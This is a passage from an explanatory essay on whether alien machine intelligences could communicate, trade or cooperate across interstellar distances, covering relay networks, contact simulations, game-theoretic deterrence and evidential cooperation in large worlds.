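Hippke expects such stations to store each message and forward it when the next link is ready. They would split long messages into bundles, perhaps send these along several routes, and add enough redundancy for the receiver to correct errors without requesting a repeat. They would also exchange their future positions and the amount of traffic waiting. Depending on whether every star or only one in a million is interesting enough to have a station, neighbours would be between 3 and 300 light years apart on average. A reply from a neighbour would then take between about 6 and 600 years. Relays improve the data rate but don't change the delay across the whole network.

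Stars can act as antennas. The Sun's gravity bends passing light and focuses it, starting about 550 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and Hippke estimates that a receiver in this region would raise data rates by a factor of about a million. Matching that with ordinary relays would take more than 10,000 of them, one every few light hours. Small stars bend light less and so make poor hubs. *Interstellar communication network. III. Locating deep space nodes* (2021), the third paper in Hippke's series, predicts stations about a metre in size, most likely between 1,000 and 2,500 Earth–Sun distances from the Sun. The distant star, the Sun and the station must lie in a line, so astronomers can work out where to look for a link to any particular star, such as Tau Ceti. A signal to a station 1,000 Earth–Sun distances away would take about six days. This prediction is specific enough to check,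 unlike most claims about alien machines, although finding nothing at one spot would rule out only one link.

John Gertz, whose work Hippke summarises, proposed relay nodes that might be anywhere, including in our solar system. They would communicate by narrow laser beams that outsiders could hardly ever intercept. Gertz explains the silence much as Ferris did, but his idea is harder to test than Hippke's version because he does not say exactly where the nodes would be.

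For a large archive, it is better to send the storage medium than to transmit the data. Hippke estimates that one human brain holds about a petabyte, which would take 250 years to transmit at a million bits per second and 90 days at a billion. The contents of all human brains would take more than a billion years even at the higher rate. But molecular storage can hold about 10^23 bits per gram, so the same data would fit into roughly 100 grams, plus about as much again for shielding and the mass of the craft. At one per cent of light speed, the craft would reach Proxima Centauri in 424 years, an average data rate of some 750 trillion bits per second.

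Miletić would send an intelligence along with the archive. His probes are self-replicating AIs that settle in a planetary system, repair themselves with local material, and watch for a technological society. Someone who wanted to talk to one would wait minutes for a reply instead of years, and would not learn where its makers lived. For the million-fold mind, those minutes would still feel like decades. The probe would have only the knowledge its makers had when they sent it, plus whatever has arrived since. Two civilisations a thousand light years apart could each have a long conversation with the other's probe, but any decision that required the makers would take two thousand years.

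### How long the members must last

Two neighbouring civilisations can fail to make contact because they exist at different times. Lares, Funes and Gramajo (2020), in *Monte Carlo estimation of the probability of causal contacts between communicating civilisations*, simulated how often this would happen. They placed civilisations, or "nodes", at random in a flat ring around the centre of a model galaxy, at the distance where they expect habitable planets. Each node broadcasts and listens in all directions with perfect efficiency until it dies. Contact means only that one node's signal reaches another while the second is alive. If two nodes are 100 light years apart, each lives for 50 years, and the second appears 80 years after the first, then the second can hear the first for 30 years, although the first never learns that the second exists.

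Lares and colleagues varied the average time between the appearance of one node and the next, the average lifetime of a node, and the distance at which nodes can detect a signal. Both times ranged from a few hundred years to a million years, and the distance from about 330 to 33,000 light years. Across 158,546 simulation runs, contact was very unlikely unless the galaxy was densely populated with long-lived nodes, and a large number of short-lived nodes did not easily make up for a lack of long-lived ones. Nodes that did make contact were especially likely to do so as soon as they began to listen, because signals from older nodes were already passing by.

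For one-way contact, this last finding is a little puzzling. If nodes appear at a steady rate, the number of others that a node hears should depend on the average lifetime divided by the average gap between new nodes, so halving the gap should help as much as doubling the lifetime. But lifetime clearly matters more when the nodes want replies. A node that lives for 500 years can get an answer only from a neighbour within 250 light years. The ring in the model covers about a billion square light years, so more than 5,000 nodes would have to be alive at once for the average node to have one such neighbour, and about ten new ones would have to appear every year. Nodes that lasted a million years could get answers from the far side of the galaxy, so only a handful would need to be alive at once.

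De Garis's machines are supposed to last for billions of years, far beyond the longest average lifetime in the simulations. If they do, the timing problem almost disappears within a galaxy, even if new machines are rare. Hippke cites similar work by the astronomer Duncan Forgan, in which a galaxy's civilisations could form a single club if their lifetimes exceed a million years, while shorter lifetimes might lead to several separate groups. So the network depends heavily on the machines lasting a very long time, and there is no evidence that they would, just as there is none for Dick's billion years.

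Lares and colleagues also excluded colonies, self-copying probes, and beacons that go on transmitting after their builders have died, though they acknowledge that such stations could help clusters of nodes persist. Ferris's library was designed for a network of short-lived members, and could last for a billion years even if none survived for more than a few thousand. On the other hand, the simulated nodes never miss a signal or fail to recognise one, as real ones presumably would.

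### Which kind of network fits which distance

A merged mind is the first kind of network to become impossible as distance grows. Hippke suggests that digital minds close enough to exchange thoughts freely might converge until an observer could no longer say whether they were one or many. How close they must be depends on how fast they think. Suppose a mind holds together only if light can cross it in what feels to it like a tenth of a second. At human speed, it could be 30,000 kilometres wide, more than twice the diameter of the Earth. At a million times human speed, it could be only 30 metres wide. A mind the size of the galaxy would have to think so slowly that it would have had less than four hours of thought since the Big Bang. The tenth of a second is a guess, but even if the parts could stay unified while waiting a subjective day for each other's signals, the galactic mind would have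 had less than 400 years of thought. A merged mind could fill a planet, and perhaps a planetary system if it thought slowly, but minds around different stars would remain separate.

Exchange networks could work over much greater distances. Members around neighbouring stars could have slow conversations. Across a galaxy or the Local Group, they would mostly read archives, occasionally receiving a reply to a question sent hundreds of thousands or millions of years earlier. Physics also allows exchanges between neighbouring groups of galaxies, so an "intergalactic network" is possible if the phrase means a few groups. A signal sent today can never reach a galaxy more than 16.5 billion light years away, and a reply can come back only from within half that distance.

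A cooperative order needs its members to follow common rules, and the delays make those rules hard to change or enforce. If a machine on the far side of the galaxy broke an agreement, the others might not find out for 100,000 years, and their response would take just as long to arrive. The agreement would have to work without quick punishment, and whether machines would have reason to keep one is a separate question. But such an order could continue after communication ended. Ord imagines a civilisation that sets its outposts on a good course before expansion separates them, so that they keep pursuing the same ends when they can no longer communicate. He also warns that their values might drift into something very different, and once they were isolated, no outpost could find out whether the others had kept to the plan.

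## Would machine intelligences that made contact have reason to cooperate?

An agreement that nobody can enforce quickly would last only if each machine valued keeping it more than breaking it. That depends on what they could gain and how much they care about gains that may take hundreds of thousands of years to arrive.

### What they could trade

De Garis expected artilects to seek each other out for better technology, and knowledge is the obvious thing to exchange. Gilster and Cooper (2020), in *SETI and Altruism*, discuss reciprocal altruism, in which one side gives now in the hope of a return later, and imagine a beacon that directs listeners to an "Encyclopedia Galactica". Machines could also keep copies of each other's archives, so that if a disaster destroyed one machine, its knowledge would survive many light years away.

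Two civilisations that expanded until they met could agree on a border instead of fighting over the same stars. They would have a strong reason to avoid war, because anything that can cross interstellar space quickly can also be used as a weapon. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates that a one-tonne spacecraft at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tons of TNT, about half his estimate for all the nuclear weapons on Earth.

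The same physics makes information the easiest good to trade. Even at a tenth of light speed, a tonne of cargo carries about twice the energy of the largest bomb ever exploded. The sender has to supply that energy, the ship has to shed it on arrival, and the recipient can't easily tell a cargo ship from a weapon. A message travels at the speed of light, poses no risk of impact, and leaves the sender with its own copy. First contact is also much more likely to come by radio than by spaceship, according to Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity*.

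Information is hard to trade, because the recipient can't judge it before reading it and has no need to give anything in return afterwards. Scientific knowledge might also lose its value. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suppose that a million years of development is enough to master the laws of nature and their uses. If so, two old machines would already know the same physics, and could offer each other only history, art and local observations.

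### How patient they would have to be

Game theorists often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two machines exchange instalments of their archives, and each must decide whether to send real work or junk before it knows what the other has sent. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both send real work, and 1 if both send junk. If only one sends junk, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single exchange, each machine does better by sending junk whatever the other sends, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

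Repeated exchanges can change this. Suppose each machine threatens to send only junk forever once it has been cheated, and let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of a point due at the next exchange. Honesty is then worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 at every later exchange, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Honesty is at least as good when *d* is 0.5 or more. The result is the same if both machines transmit all the time, because a cheat still gains for one full round trip before the retaliation reaches it.

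For a perfectly patient machine, *d* is the chance that the relationship will survive until the next exchange, so the threat works only if that chance is at least 50%. The longer each exchange takes, the lower the yearly risk of the relationship ending has to be.

| Time for one exchange | Highest yearly discount or failure rate | Average life of a relationship that fails at that rate |
|---|---|---|
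| 8.5 years (Proxima Centauri) | about 8% | 12 years |
| 600 years (relay stations 300 light years apart) | 0.12% | 870 years |
| 200,000 years (across the Milky Way) | 3.5 in a million | 290,000 years |
| 5 million years (Andromeda) | 1.4 in ten million | 7.2 million years |

This rate includes impatience and everything else that could end the arrangement, including the destruction of either machine and a change in what either one wants. So immortality alone is not enough. Suppose neither machine can die, but each has a one in 100,000 chance every year of turning into a mind that no longer cares about the deal. The chance that both still care after 200,000 years is about 2 per cent, which is far too low for the threat to work.

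Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons why old civilisations might be patient. They have probably reduced the dangers they face, so they have less need to take rewards early. They could pause while they wait, as Hippke also suggests. And impatient civilisations may never start projects that take millions of years, so whoever acts on the largest scales is probably patient. These are decent reasons to expect patience, but they don't show that a mind will want the same things after 200,000 years. A paused civilisation could also still be destroyed.

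The threshold of 0.5 also depends on the payoffs, which are only illustrative. If sending real work takes almost no effort, a cheat gains little by sending junk instead. With a payoff for cheating of 3.1 rather than 5, the required discount factor falls to about 0.05. The tolerable rate across the Milky Way then rises to 15 in a million a year, which is easier to meet but still demanding. Exchanging information that takes little effort to send is therefore a safer basis for cooperation than a bargain such as disarmament, where a cheat might gain everything.

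Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two machines that expect junk from each other will both keep sending it, however patient they are. Threatening to retaliate forever is also risky when a damaged message can look like cheating, so sensible machines would probably forgive a few failures.

### Promises that nobody can check

Korhonen assumes that a civilisation could do little to verify another's claim to be peaceful without visiting it. Some trades avoid the problem. A machine can check a mathematical proof when it arrives, or build a design and see whether it works, although the design might also do something else. It can also watch its own border, but a promise to keep no weapons is much harder to check because the other side could hide them deep inside its territory.

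An agreement may need less checking if its members carry it out automatically. Ord's outposts, whose course is set before they lose touch, would be an example, and Sandberg and colleagues think such decisions are especially likely to hold if they are self-enforcing. But this works for branches of one civilisation, which can settle the rules before they separate, and strangers who meet across light years have had no chance to do that. Lack of verification is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a cooperative order than to an exchange network.

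### Unequal partners and clashing goals

Machines that differ in age by billions of years might also differ greatly in power. A rule is a norm if members follow it because they expect one another to do so. If one member can impose the rule with almost no effort, the others are just obeying that member. De Garis's "galactic artilect club" could be like this, with the oldest member deciding who gets in and on what terms.

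Korhonen replies that even very unequal civilisations could gain from trade because of comparative advantage. Even if one side is better at everything, both can gain if the stronger side concentrates on the work where its lead is largest and the weaker side on the work where that lead is smallest. This gives the stronger side a reason to trade, but not to offer fair terms or to trade for what it could easily take. A better reply is that technology may have a ceiling. If a million years is enough to reach it, a machine ten million years old and one a billion years old would have much the same weapons and defences. The older one might still hold far more territory, but it would have to fight for the rest at long range against an opponent with equal technology. The ceiling would therefore make old machines better able to bargain as equals, although it would also leave them with little science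 to exchange.

Their goals may also be incompatible. Berezin (2018) argues in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* that the first life to spread between the stars destroys all its competitors, probably without noticing them, as a construction crew demolishes an anthill. One bad actor would be enough to do this, as with Hester's self-copying machines. Berezin's example is a rogue AI that fills a whole supercluster of galaxies.

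Machines with incompatible goals may still be able to bargain. Two machines that want the same galaxy for different purposes would both lose if they wrecked it in a war. Sandberg and colleagues point out that nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more resources, which the machines could either divide or fight over. They add that a civilisation unsure of its own values might make room for those of others as a hedge.

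Berezin's bad actor could ruin such a bargain only if it could seize places that others already held. Sandberg and colleagues consider it possible that invasion over interstellar distances is impractical. In that case, the bad actor could take all the empty space but would have to stop at its neighbours' borders. Nobody knows whether attack or defence has the advantage at such distances. If Berezin is right, a network might still exist, but all its members would be copies of the winner.

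### Striking first

Fear might prevent machines from cooperating even if they have no quarrel. According to the "dark forest" argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, a civilisation that detects another should destroy it at once, because the other might do the same. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, describe this as a Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks because it fears an attack. They doubt that either side could translate the other's messages, so neither may be able to reassure the other. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, applies the argument to alien machines.

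The fear is stronger if a rival could advance unexpectedly fast. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes an extreme case, a vessel heading roughly towards Earth at within a few billionths of light speed. Because of its motion, its crew would see the 10,000 years from hunter-gatherers to the Voyager probes pass in less than a year. The paper treats such sudden growth as a strong motive to hide, or to destroy possible rivals early.

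*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) tested the argument in a simulation. Its civilisations grow in power, see one another's technology imperfectly, and take turns to hide, attack or do nothing. Some also reason about what the others believe. Selfish civilisations always produced a warlike universe, and even civilisations that would rather not harm others sometimes struck first when they were unsure of a neighbour's intentions. But in this model attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target.

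Korhonen argues against striking first because of delays and failures that the simulation leaves out. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. An attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived, and the victim might have built colonies or defences by then. A few survivors could restore the threat. Korhonen says 5,000 people growing by 1 per cent a year would number seven billion again in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, which is still short by galactic standards.

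To escape punishment, an attacker would have to find all the vital targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and face no unseen third party willing to act against it. If it were 95 per cent sure of each condition, the chance of punishment would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent. At 90 per cent, it would be 34 per cent. Korhonen adds that a weak-looking civilisation might be bait set out by a stronger one to expose aggressors.

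Korhonen's percentages are illustrations, and a machine spread over thousands of stars might accept the loss of a few. He answers that such a machine would have little to fear from the victim and so no security reason to attack. He doesn't claim that this would deter attacks out of ideology or carelessness.

*Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) argues that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many more exist and that something keeps them from attacking. If both sides reasoned this way, neither would expect an attack, so neither would strike first out of fear. This is only a weak reason to expect cooperation, however, because the others might be held back by distance or good hiding places, neither of which would help a network form.

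Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and found that ten assume all the players are known. His own model drops that assumption. In one example, an agent faces a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking it. Over three time steps, with nobody else involved, the agent can expect to be present for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking is certain to remain the better choice only if the agent believes the chance that an unseen party will act is 44.5 per cent or less. Above that, the better choice depends on what the agent believes the unseen party would do.

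Over 200 later steps, the limit falls to 3.9 per cent, mainly because strangers might help an agent that hadn't struck anyone. If they never help, the limit stays at about 47 per cent. Dam's result shows that nobody can justify a first strike from facts about the target alone, even when the target is a known aggressor. It doesn't show that peace is always safer, and Dam doesn't recommend a course of action.

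Hiding is not clearly the best policy either. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* models a civilisation whose listeners may want either to talk to it or to plunder it. In this model, the best strategy is to signal occasionally, at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the risk. That rate can be extremely low, but it is not zero.

### One club or many cliques

If machines cooperated, they might form several groups with different rules. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, simulated civilisations in a ring of the Milky Way between about 20,000 and 33,000 light years from its centre. He gave each a random position, an arrival time and a lifetime. The first to arrive founded a group, and a later one joined if the founder's signal could reach it before it arose and both lived long enough to communicate. The earliest civilisation left out then founded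 a second group, and so on until every civilisation belonged to one. Forgan ran the simulation 30 times for each setting.

When civilisations lasted an average of 100,000 years, the founders had usually died out before most of the others appeared. When arrival times had a standard deviation of 100 million years, almost every civilisation was alone in its group unless there were more than 300 of them. With a standard deviation of one million years and over 1,000 civilisations, the number of groups fell to about three.

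A single club needed many civilisations that appeared close together in time and lasted a long time. With 500 civilisations, the average lifetime had to exceed about 250,000 years, though Forgan gives the requirement as well over a million years in his conclusions. He thinks civilisations are unlikely to appear so close together, because something would have to synchronise evolution across the galaxy. Gamma-ray bursts can sterilise planets, but their reach is too short to do this.

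De Garis's machines might be more likely to form a single club, since he supposes they would last for billions of years. Forgan reports that one long-lived founder was not enough in his simulations. But under his rule, a founder that outlived every later arrival would miss only the civilisations that arose before its signal reached them, and the signal would reach the whole region within about 65,000 years of the founder's start. Very long lives would therefore make a single club much more likely, even if civilisations arose over a span of 100 million years.

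Forgan had earlier tested a stricter idea, that each civilisation passes its culture to the next one to arise. In the simulations in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (Forgan, 2011), this chain broke in all 30 galaxies of the sparsest kind. Some gaps between arrivals lasted about 300 million years, but others were too short for light to travel from one civilisation to the next.

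Both studies measure who could have heard from whom, and Forgan treats hearing as cultural influence. But a machine could read a founder's whole archive and still reject the founder's rules. Cliques might also drift apart or merge after contact, which the simulations don't cover. Forgan expects that any galaxy-wide rule would probably have been imposed on some members against their will. Cliques with different rules could still exchange information, so his results count more against a galactic order than against a galactic network.

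### Those who would stay out

Some civilisations might not want to join. Haqq-Misra and Baum argue in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) that exponential growth may be unsustainable on a galactic scale, as it is on Earth, so the civilisations that last are those that grow slowly. These could still send signals or small probes, and staying at home would make them less threatening as partners. But they would be harder to find and might see little need for allies or agreed borders.

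Others might be waiting for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković propose that old civilisations have claimed their territory and are now dormant, which they call aestivation, after the sleep of animals through a hot summer. Computing can take less energy in a colder universe because erasing one bit of information uses at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is a constant. This minimum is called Landauer's limit. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and the same amount of energy could then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures.

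The proposal explains the silence only if such civilisations arose early, spread widely, solved their internal disputes, and can hold their territory while using very little energy. Sleepers would be extremely patient, which suits the repeated game, and they would badly want others to respect their borders. But they would have little to say while they slept, and they might sleep too long to rejoin a network. Ord estimates that neighbouring groups of galaxies will stay within reach of ours for about 150 billion years, while even the earlier waking date that Sandberg and colleagues consider is 270 billion years away, so civilisations in different groups would have to make any exchange before they slept.

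The main physical objection is that waiting for the universe to cool gains them nothing yet. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) points out that a computer doesn't have to release its waste heat into the sky. Erasing a bit means moving disorder out of the memory, and anything that has not yet reached equilibrium can absorb that disorder. For example, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can clear the memory by moving its disorder into the cold body. Each bit erased uses up one bit of order, whatever the temperature of space.

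Today's universe is full of such unevenness. On this account, waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter within its reach and used up all the unevenness in it. Bennett and colleagues checked with Sandberg that they had summarised his argument fairly, but they admit that their own model leaves out much of the physics of an expanding universe. If they are right, the cooling of space gives a machine that wants to compute as much as possible an extra reason to seize matter now, which would bring it into contact with its neighbours while it is awake.

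## Could they coordinate without ever communicating?

Threats and agreements depend on signals, which may take hundreds of thousands of years to arrive or never arrive. A few philosophers and AI researchers have proposed a kind of cooperation that needs no signals. If two machines reason in much the same way, each can learn something about the other's decision from its own. The proposal would apply even to machines in galaxies that no message from here can reach.

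### Two machines and one decision

Suppose two machines have no contact, and each can choose whether to give the other a benefit *b* at a loss of *c* to itself. Nothing can travel between them, so the benefit must come from something a machine does at home that the other would value, such as protecting a kind of life the other cares about wherever it exists. Neither will ever find out what the other did.

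With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the first machine's payoffs are:

| | The second machine pays | The second machine doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| The first machine pays | 4 | −1 |
| The first machine doesn't pay | 5 | 0 |

Whatever the second machine does, the first is better off by 1 if it doesn't cooperate. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but the machines play it only once and neither can retaliate.

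Now suppose that both machines run the same program on the same information, and know it. They can't make different choices from each other, so each gets 4 if both pay and 0 if neither does. In this case, paying looks like the better choice.

Most pairs of machines would be less alike than this. Let *p* be the probability that the second machine helps if the first does not, and *p* + *r* the probability that it helps if the first does. The first machine then expects (*p* + *r*) × *b* − *c* from helping and *p* × *b* from not helping. The difference is *r* × *b* − *c*, so helping is better whenever *r* × *b* is greater than *c*. If a machine gives up *c* = 1 by helping and gains *b* = 5 when the other helps, *r* has to be more than 0.2. With these values, helping is worth 1.5 more than not helping if *r* is 0.5, and 0.5 less if *r* is 0.1.

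This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. A causal theorist can accept every number above and still refuse to pay, because nothing the first machine does can change the probability *q* that the second will pay. The first machine therefore expects 5*q* − 1 from paying and 5*q* from not paying. On this view, paying because it would be good news about the other machine is a mistake, like avoiding the doctor for fear of a bad diagnosis.

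### From twenty letters to a large universe

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularized the argument in *Scientific American* in 1983, calling it "superrationality". *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) presents a simplified version of his game. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without consulting one another. A player who answers C gives each of the other nineteen $2, while a player who answers D gets $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone answers C, but only $5 if everyone answers D.

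The formula shows why large groups matter. A player who answers C gives up $5. If that choice raises each of the other nineteen players' chance of answering C by *r*, the player gains an expected 38*r* dollars from their answers, so *r* needs to be only about 0.13 to make up for the $5. But when Hofstadter tried a version on his friends, fourteen defected and six cooperated. One of the six had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to report that he had defected.

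Oesterheld thinks superrationality rarely matters between people on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about what others will do than our own choice provides. In one of his variations, a postal worker who predicts the answers almost perfectly tells a player that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. The player's own answer then adds almost no evidence about the others, so the reason to cooperate disappears. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". A player who had committed to cooperating before meeting the postal worker could still cooperate, and Oesterheld favours decision theories that build in such commitments. Without those commitments, this kind of cooperation works best between machines that know nothing of one another's behaviour, and a network that let them watch each other would weaken it.

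He extended the argument to a universe far larger than the part we can see. Imagine a machine that cares only about reducing suffering, in a region where little suffering remains. It could use its resources to remove the last traces, or to create art and science that others would value a hundred times as much. Elsewhere, a machine that cares about art has more than it needs, in a region full of suffering that it could relieve using few resources. Each would prefer that both helped the other's cause. If they reason alike, each has a reason to help, because its own choice is evidence of what the other will choose.

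The help doesn't have to be mutual. If A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A, then A still has a reason to help B, because A's choice is evidence about what C will do in a similar position. But all three must care about what happens in places they will never reach. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, an introduction to the idea, assume their readers care about such places. When a commenter objected that many people don't, the reply conceded that this would limit the recommendations that follow from the argument.

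The idea is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds. Only a small group of people has worked on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists publications from 2017 to 2025, some written at the Center or its predecessor, but the subject is not currently one of the Center's research priorities.

### Would other minds accept the reasoning?

Human experts disagree about the decision theory. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers a player either a closed box alone or that box plus an open one containing $1,000. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. Evidential theorists take one box because those who do so nearly always get the million, while causal theorists take both because the contents are already fixed. In a survey of philosophers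 published in 2014, which Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 20 per cent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

Critics also argue that evidential reasoning gives bad advice in everyday cases. Suppose a gene causes both fatal throat abscesses and a liking for chewing gum, while the gum protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Everyone should therefore chew gum, but a naive evidential reasoner refuses because chewing would be a sign of having the gene.

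Oesterheld gives two replies. First, the gene links chewing to illness by causing both, whereas two similar machines agree because they work through the same reasoning. Some decision theories count only the second kind of link, so they recommend both chewing gum and cooperating with copies. Second, the gene presumably works by making people want gum, so someone who decides by studying the mortality figures learns little from that decision about whether they have the gene. These replies answer the chewing gum objection, but they don't show that a causal theorist is wrong to refuse to pay in the original game.

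No experiment could settle the question either. If a machine cooperates with its exact copy and both do well, the causal theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so the machine could have done even better by refusing. Even if old alien machines converge on whatever methods of reasoning succeed, as we might expect, they won't necessarily converge on one decision theory, because success can't favour one theory over another where their disagreement has no observable consequences.

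One partial exception is a machine that reasons causally and expects to be copied tomorrow. It has a reason to rewrite itself today as a cooperator, because the change will cause its copies to cooperate. A civilisation could therefore commit its outposts to cooperating before they lose touch. But the change wouldn't lead the machine to cooperate with others that are not copies of its future self.

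A machine's choice is also evidence only about machines that reason about the problem in a similar way. If a machine cooperates purely because of this argument, its choice is no evidence about machines that have never considered the argument or have rejected it. If most old machines are causal reasoners, only the rest could take part in evidential cooperation.

Competition might reduce that remainder further. A cooperating machine uses resources for other minds' aims and gets no energy or matter in return, because the benefit arrives in places it can't reach. If machines compete as Hester describes, those that keep everything for their own growth could overrun the cooperators. A machine with secure borders could more safely be generous.

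### How alike must they be?

Even among machines that accept the argument, the correlation between two minds with different origins might be tiny. Oesterheld replies that a large universe makes up for this. Suppose that 99.99 per cent of agents are not correlated with us, but a billion are, and each of those is one percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do. We should then expect ten million more cooperators if we cooperate.

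The correlation could also be negative, so that one machine's cooperation makes others less likely to cooperate. But this can't be common in a large group, because two machines that both do the opposite of a third must do the same as each other. According to Oesterheld, if *n* machines each either cooperate or don't, the average covariance between pairs, which measures how far their choices match, can't fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)). Its maximum is 1/4, so with a million machines the largest possible positive average is about a million times the size of the largest negative one.

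Large numbers solve only part of the problem, because they increase the losses from cooperation as well as the gains. A machine's choice is also evidence about what other machines with the same values will choose, and when those machines cooperate, they do less for those values. Suppose there are a billion machines of its own kind and a billion of another. Each one that cooperates gives up 1 unit of what its own kind values and produces 5 units of what the other kind values. If the machine's choice to cooperate raises the chance that each of the others will cooperate by 1 percentage point for the other kind and 3 for its own, it expects its values to gain 50 million units and lose 30 million. If the figure for its own kind is 10 points instead, the loss is 100 million units, and it should refuse.

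The answers would be the same with a trillion machines of each kind. Cooperation is worthwhile if a machine's correlation with the other kind is more than a fifth as strong as its correlation with its own kind. In general, when the two kinds are equally common, this ratio has to exceed *c*/*b*. Nguyen and Aldred regard the real ratio as highly contested, though Nguyen thinks it is probably high enough.

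In support of a high ratio, Oesterheld points out that a decision theory is compatible with almost any set of values, so two minds could reason alike and want different things. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, but that thesis is only that such combinations are possible. A machine's origins might shape both how it reasons and what it wants. Machines built by similar species could then reason alike and want similar things, so each would be strongly correlated with the machines it has least need to trade with. Nobody can measure how closely reasoning and values are linked, even for minds on Earth.

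### A compromise that nobody has discussed

A machine that decides to cooperate must still work out what the others want and how much weight to give each. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which the parties never meet. Each agent belongs to a type, defined by its values and circumstances, and has beliefs about how common the other types are. A type benefits from cooperation if it expects to gain more from the other types' compromises than it loses from its own.

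The gains can shrink quickly as these beliefs diverge. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types have equal resources and can invest them in either type's values, and returns grow as the square root of the investment. If each type believes half of all agents belong to the other type, the best even-handed compromise raises the expected value for both by about 41 per cent. If each believes only a quarter do, the gain is about 5 per cent, and at a tenth it is about 0.6 per cent. A lower estimate reduces the gain because each type expects less help from the other and has less reason to invest in the other's values. When returns diminish faster, as with a logarithm, the gains are larger and fall more slowly.

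The cooperators must also choose the same compromise. Treutlein proves that, to leave no possible gain unused, they must all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. But in the model, everyone prefers many different outcomes to no cooperation, and the machines can't discuss which to choose. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Because it follows from a few plausible principles, machines might each arrive at it independently, much as two people who have lost each other in a city might both go to the main station.

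This solution depends on what would happen without a deal, and it is unclear what that means when nobody has negotiated. It is also sometimes unstable, because a group of types could do better by compromising only among themselves. Under some assumptions about how outsiders respond, Treutlein finds cases with no stable compromise. The danger Forgan found, that several cliques form instead of one club, could therefore arise even without delays.

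The machines would also have to guess one another's values. Oesterheld thinks that studying biological and cultural evolution could provide weak evidence about them. Finnveden argues in *Implications of ECL* that evidential cooperation gives us reason to care more about what evolved aliens want for the universe as a whole. But evolution provides much less evidence about the goals of machines, which may not share their makers' values.

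Some actions might help distant agents even without detailed knowledge of them. Oesterheld considers two neighbours in a prisoner's dilemma whose combined payoff is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does, and 2 if neither does. If the two neighbours' values are equally common elsewhere, a third party that cooperates with distant agents who hold those values should encourage both neighbours to cooperate. Evidential cooperation could therefore give a machine a reason to make peace between others, even if it had no stake in their conflict.

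### Trading with a model of someone

Acausal trade is a related idea that depends less on similarity. Each agent has a model of the other, perhaps a copy of its source code, and does a favour only if the model predicts a favour in return. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, in which each player repeats the other's last move, except that the agents predict each other's behaviour instead of playing repeatedly.

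The obvious difficulty is an endless loop. To predict B, A must work out what B predicts about A, which depends on what A predicts about B, and so on. Programs can sometimes escape this. Suppose each program cooperates outright one time in a hundred, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its answer. The chain of simulations will eventually reach a program that cooperates outright, and every program before it will then cooperate too.

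Acausal trade requires much more knowledge than evidential cooperation does. A machine beyond the horizon can't send its source code, so a trading partner would have to work out from physics and evolution what kinds of mind probably exist and what each would do. In a very large universe, a machine might imagine one partner that would reward an action and another that would punish it, with no obvious way to tell which was more common. Oesterheld notes that people usually discuss acausal trade only for superintelligent AI systems, but he thinks humans could already use superrational reasoning.

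Agents that can offer conditional favours can also make conditional threats. Nobody makes a threat in evidential cooperation, but Treutlein warns that threats might still matter if the parties imagine how a real negotiation would have gone. If each party's fallback is the action that would most strengthen its bargaining position, the resulting compromise can leave some of them worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

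### The cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) extends these ideas to the whole of existence. He defines the cosmic host as the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members could include superintelligences, galactic civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods.

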